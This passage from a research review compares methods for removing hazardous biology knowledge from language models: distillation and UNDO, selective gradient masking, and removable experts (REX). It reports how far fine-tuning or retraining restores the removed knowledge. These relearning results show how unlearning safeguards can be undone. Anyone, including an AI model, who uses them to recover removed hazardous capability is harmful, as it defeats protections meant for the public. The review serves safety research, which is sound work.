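The benefit partly extended to medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. With weighted gradient ascent, damage to knowledge of these subjects was again about four times lower in the well-separated models. The RMU results showed no clear pattern.

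This comparison is cleaner than most in the field because only the model changed, while the data and unlearning methods stayed the same. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the altered training may have changed other properties of the models. Their experiment also measures only the side effects of unlearning. They ran no relearning test, so biology knowledge might return just as fast in a well-separated model as in an ordinary one. Weight divergence regularization, a method designed to resist tampering, gained the least from separation.

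### How far planted knowledge resembles the real thing

In all these experiments, researchers know where the knowledge is, or how separate it is, because someone arranged it. Deeb and Roger's warning about knowledge added late therefore applies, and newer evidence suggests that such knowledge is also easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made a matched comparison of fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in two models that handle both images and text. It paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the invented ones by fine-tuning. Under negative preference optimization with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the training data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

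Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a difference between unlearning fine-tuned knowledge and unlearning pretrained knowledge. A model can lose what it learned in fine-tuning without losing anything else, because restoring its earlier weights would remove only that knowledge. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier weights to restore. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that forgets enough of it must also lose some other knowledge.

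Unlearning Hwiyeong Lee's planted authors has this kind of shortcut, since the model existed without them one training phase earlier. LACUNA's mixed training is more realistic, but it began after the smaller model had been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and it planted isolated personal details. Knowledge of how to grow a pathogen would draw on thousands of documents and a great deal of ordinary biology. The models of Wybitul and colleagues learned biology throughout pretraining, but they are tiny, and in most of them an unusual training method produced the separation.

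Even if the planting were perfect, there might still be no true region for a localization method to find in an ordinary model. LACUNA concedes that such a model may not keep what it memorizes in any compact set of weights.

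## Distillation and keeping knowledge apart during training

If an ordinary model has no compact region of weights that holds its dangerous knowledge, developers could rebuild the model without that knowledge. They could also choose during training which weights will hold it, and delete those weights before release.

### Copying a filtered model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. AI companies often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their large models.

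Bruce Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test how much unlearning can achieve by training a model's outputs. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. They also trained a filtered model of the same design on the English text alone. Unlearning researchers usually lack such a model for comparison, but training one was practical at this size.

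The filtered model then served as the teacher for both the model that already knew Korean and a new network with random weights. Both students learned to match its predictions almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English, so it would have been hard to distinguish them by their outputs.

The researchers next retrained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and comparing each model's fastest recovery. The student that had started out knowing Korean relearned it quickly, while the new network relearned it about as slowly as the filtered model. A second experiment gave the same result with a 300-million-weight model, using multiplication and division as the forget set and addition and subtraction as the retain set.

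At best, behavioural methods make a model's outputs match those of a model that never saw the forget set. Here the match was nearly perfect and the unlearning still didn't last, so a better loss on the outputs is unlikely to make it last. The result also means that editing the true region and editing a random one, which scored alike in Hwiyeong Lee's experiment, could still have led to different relearning speeds.

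The distillation experiment does not directly test localized unlearning, because distillation could change any weight in the student and nothing in the loss favored the weights that stored Korean. The researchers had not located those weights and did not try changing only them. Half of the training text was Korean, so the knowledge may have occupied much of the model.

### Damaging a model and repairing it

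A developer who had a filtered model could release it without distilling it. Bruce Lee and colleagues therefore tried using ordinary unlearned models as teachers, which they made with gradient difference, entropy maximization and RMU. Students that started from random weights relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model. The quality of the teacher mattered. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with about 80% and 1.3% for the entropy maximization teacher. The RMU teacher's student also resisted retraining less well.

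Training a student from scratch takes about as much computing as training the original model. To lower the cost, the researchers developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind that normally initializes a new network, and β scales the noise. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. With α = 0 the unlearned model stays as it is, and with both at 1 the student is a new network. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the student, ideally until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set.

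A higher α makes the unlearning last longer, but the repair then takes more compute. In the Korean experiment the trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. In arithmetic, the damage made little difference until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a filtered model did, using 60 to 80% of the compute of retraining from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. UNDO still takes much more compute than ordinary unlearning methods such as entropy maximization, which took at most 100 training steps in these experiments.

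UNDO did less well on dangerous knowledge. For the WMDP test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the researchers used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. UNDO made both RMU and entropy maximization more resistant to retraining, but the resulting models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between lasting removal and general knowledge.

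Damaging the model more, at α = 0.6, worked well in the synthetic tasks, but it left Gemma's MMLU accuracy at 25% after the repair, the level of guessing. The researchers attribute this to a lack of distillation data. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's pretraining, while repairing the synthetic models at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for Korean and 20% for arithmetic. They expect that a company with the original data and more compute would do better, but their experiments don't test this.

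Bruce Lee has since gone further and argued that lasting removal from a trained model may be impossible without a lot of compute. In his view, the same weights support many abilities, so removing one means rebuilding structure that the others use, and the compute needed grows with the amount of structure that has to change. He makes an exception for models that are truly sparse and fully interpretable, which do not yet exist at the scale of the leading systems. In such a model, a developer could locate the weights that hold the knowledge and change little else. He suspects that ordinary models don't allow this kind of removal because existing methods have failed, but his own experiments did not include a localized method.

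If lasting removal requires extensive damage, a model's distance from its original weights might predict how well its unlearning will last. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *From Dormant to Deleted*, but in small image classifiers, not language models. With many unlearning methods, retraining on the retain set alone raised accuracy on forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%, and the methods that moved the weights furthest resisted this recovery best. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (August 2026) replied in *Distance Is Not Enough* that which weights move matters more. Their score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned language models, its rank correlation with recovery after retraining was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance (−1 would be a perfect prediction). This favors localization,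 but the 30 models had learned the facts by fine-tuning on TOFU, and the score mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that adjust many weights slightly. Chen and colleagues also built a deletion method on the same principle, which cut a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%. Retraining on the retain set did not restore the lost accuracy, but the method also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%.

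### Reserving weights before training

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, but the filter has to recognize that knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so using it discards more than 8% of the training data. A more lenient filter would discard less data but miss more hazardous text, and a large model may learn a lot from the few documents that get through.

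Their alternative is selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to separate biology from other knowledge. It refines gradient routing, a 2024 method that controls which weights each training example can change. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Before training, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer for biology. They then applied a different rule to each of three groups of articles.

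| Articles | Reserved weights while the model reads | Weights that training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as other subjects | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabeled | On | All weights |

The first rule keeps labeled biology out of the weights not reserved for it, and the second trains those weights to work without the reserved ones. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They had chosen where to store the biology knowledge, so they didn't need interpretability to find it.

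The method is meant to tolerate imperfect labels. Once the reserved weights handle biology, an unlabeled article about biology should mostly change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

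They then retrained the Wikipedia models on an even mix of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until each model predicted biology text as well as one trained normally on all of Wikipedia. The RMU model took only 50 steps, and the model trained with selective gradient masking took 350. A weakly filtered model, which had trained without the biology articles, took 325. A strictly filtered one, which had also trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science, took 350.

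Because the filtered models provide a baseline, the result is good evidence that deleting the reserved weights left about as little of the material in the model as if the model had never learned it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering alone makes relearning slow.

A model may also relearn slowly because it is worse at everything. After deletion, the masked model did slightly worse on general knowledge than the filtered ones, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general performance was similar to the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, so its weaker general performance doesn't fully explain the slow relearning. But it recovered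 faster at first, which suggests that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially.

The masking also makes training less efficient. On general knowledge, the final model was about as good as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute (the paper also gives the figure as 6%). This compute penalty was 38% on medicine, chemistry and earth science, compared with 7% for weak filtering and 67% for strict filtering. A developer could in principle keep the reserved weights for vetted users and delete them from the public version, but with these settings even the full model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. A looser form of masking reduced this to 30%, but deleting the weights then removed less biology knowledge.

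It is unclear how well any of this would work in a large model. The Wikipedia models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology also probably made up a much larger share of the models' training text than weapons knowledge does of a real corpus.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Selective gradient masking has to begin with pretraining, so it can't be used on models that already exist. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea for such models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, such as 8 out of 256 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they used.

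REX adds eight new experts to every layer. They start as copies of the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and REX shrinks the weights of the originals. In the training that follows, hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. (In the Qwen biology run, the copies themselves stayed fixed during this stage.) Ordinary text can't use the new experts, so the original experts learn to process it without them and lose some of their hazardous knowledge. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and runs RMU on some of the remaining layers to clean up.

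Choosing which experts to copy is a rough form of localization, but Jin and colleagues, like Shilov and colleagues, decide where the knowledge should go without finding everywhere it was already stored. In Qwen3.5, much of it remained outside the new experts. Deleting them lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the RMU clean-up then lowered it to 32.4%. The same clean-up on the original model, without new experts, left accuracy at 41.6%. The full procedure also reduced MMLU accuracy from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health subjects.

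To test whether the removal would last, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. Accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. With RMU alone, which had been the best of the nine baselines before fine-tuning, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

However, only the developer can get the 42.8% result, because people who download the public model don't have the new experts. Jin and colleagues put these experts back before fine-tuning, so that hazardous knowledge would collect there again, and deleted them afterwards. When they fine-tuned the model without putting the experts back, accuracy rose to 63.0%. The last column of the table gives the rise as a share of the points that unlearning had removed.

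| Treatment of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Lost points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% | – |
| RMU baseline | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| REX's RMU clean-up only | 41.6% | 78.8% | 89% |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% | 60% |
| REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 20% |

The 63.0% is almost exactly Qwen3.5's accuracy after the deletion and before the clean-up. Fine-tuning apparently reversed RMU's effect but not the deletion's. A second model, Intern-S2, showed the same pattern, with 64.3% before the clean-up and 64.6% after fine-tuning. In the third, Gemma 4, accuracy rose only to 55.7%, well below the 70.2% before the clean-up, so some of RMU's effect remained.

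Jin and colleagues removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data and did not try to recover the knowledge deliberately by retraining any of the unlearned models on hazardous text. Anyone trying to recover it would probably start with such text. Even without it, fine-tuning restored 60% of the lost points in the version of Qwen3.5 that the public would receive.
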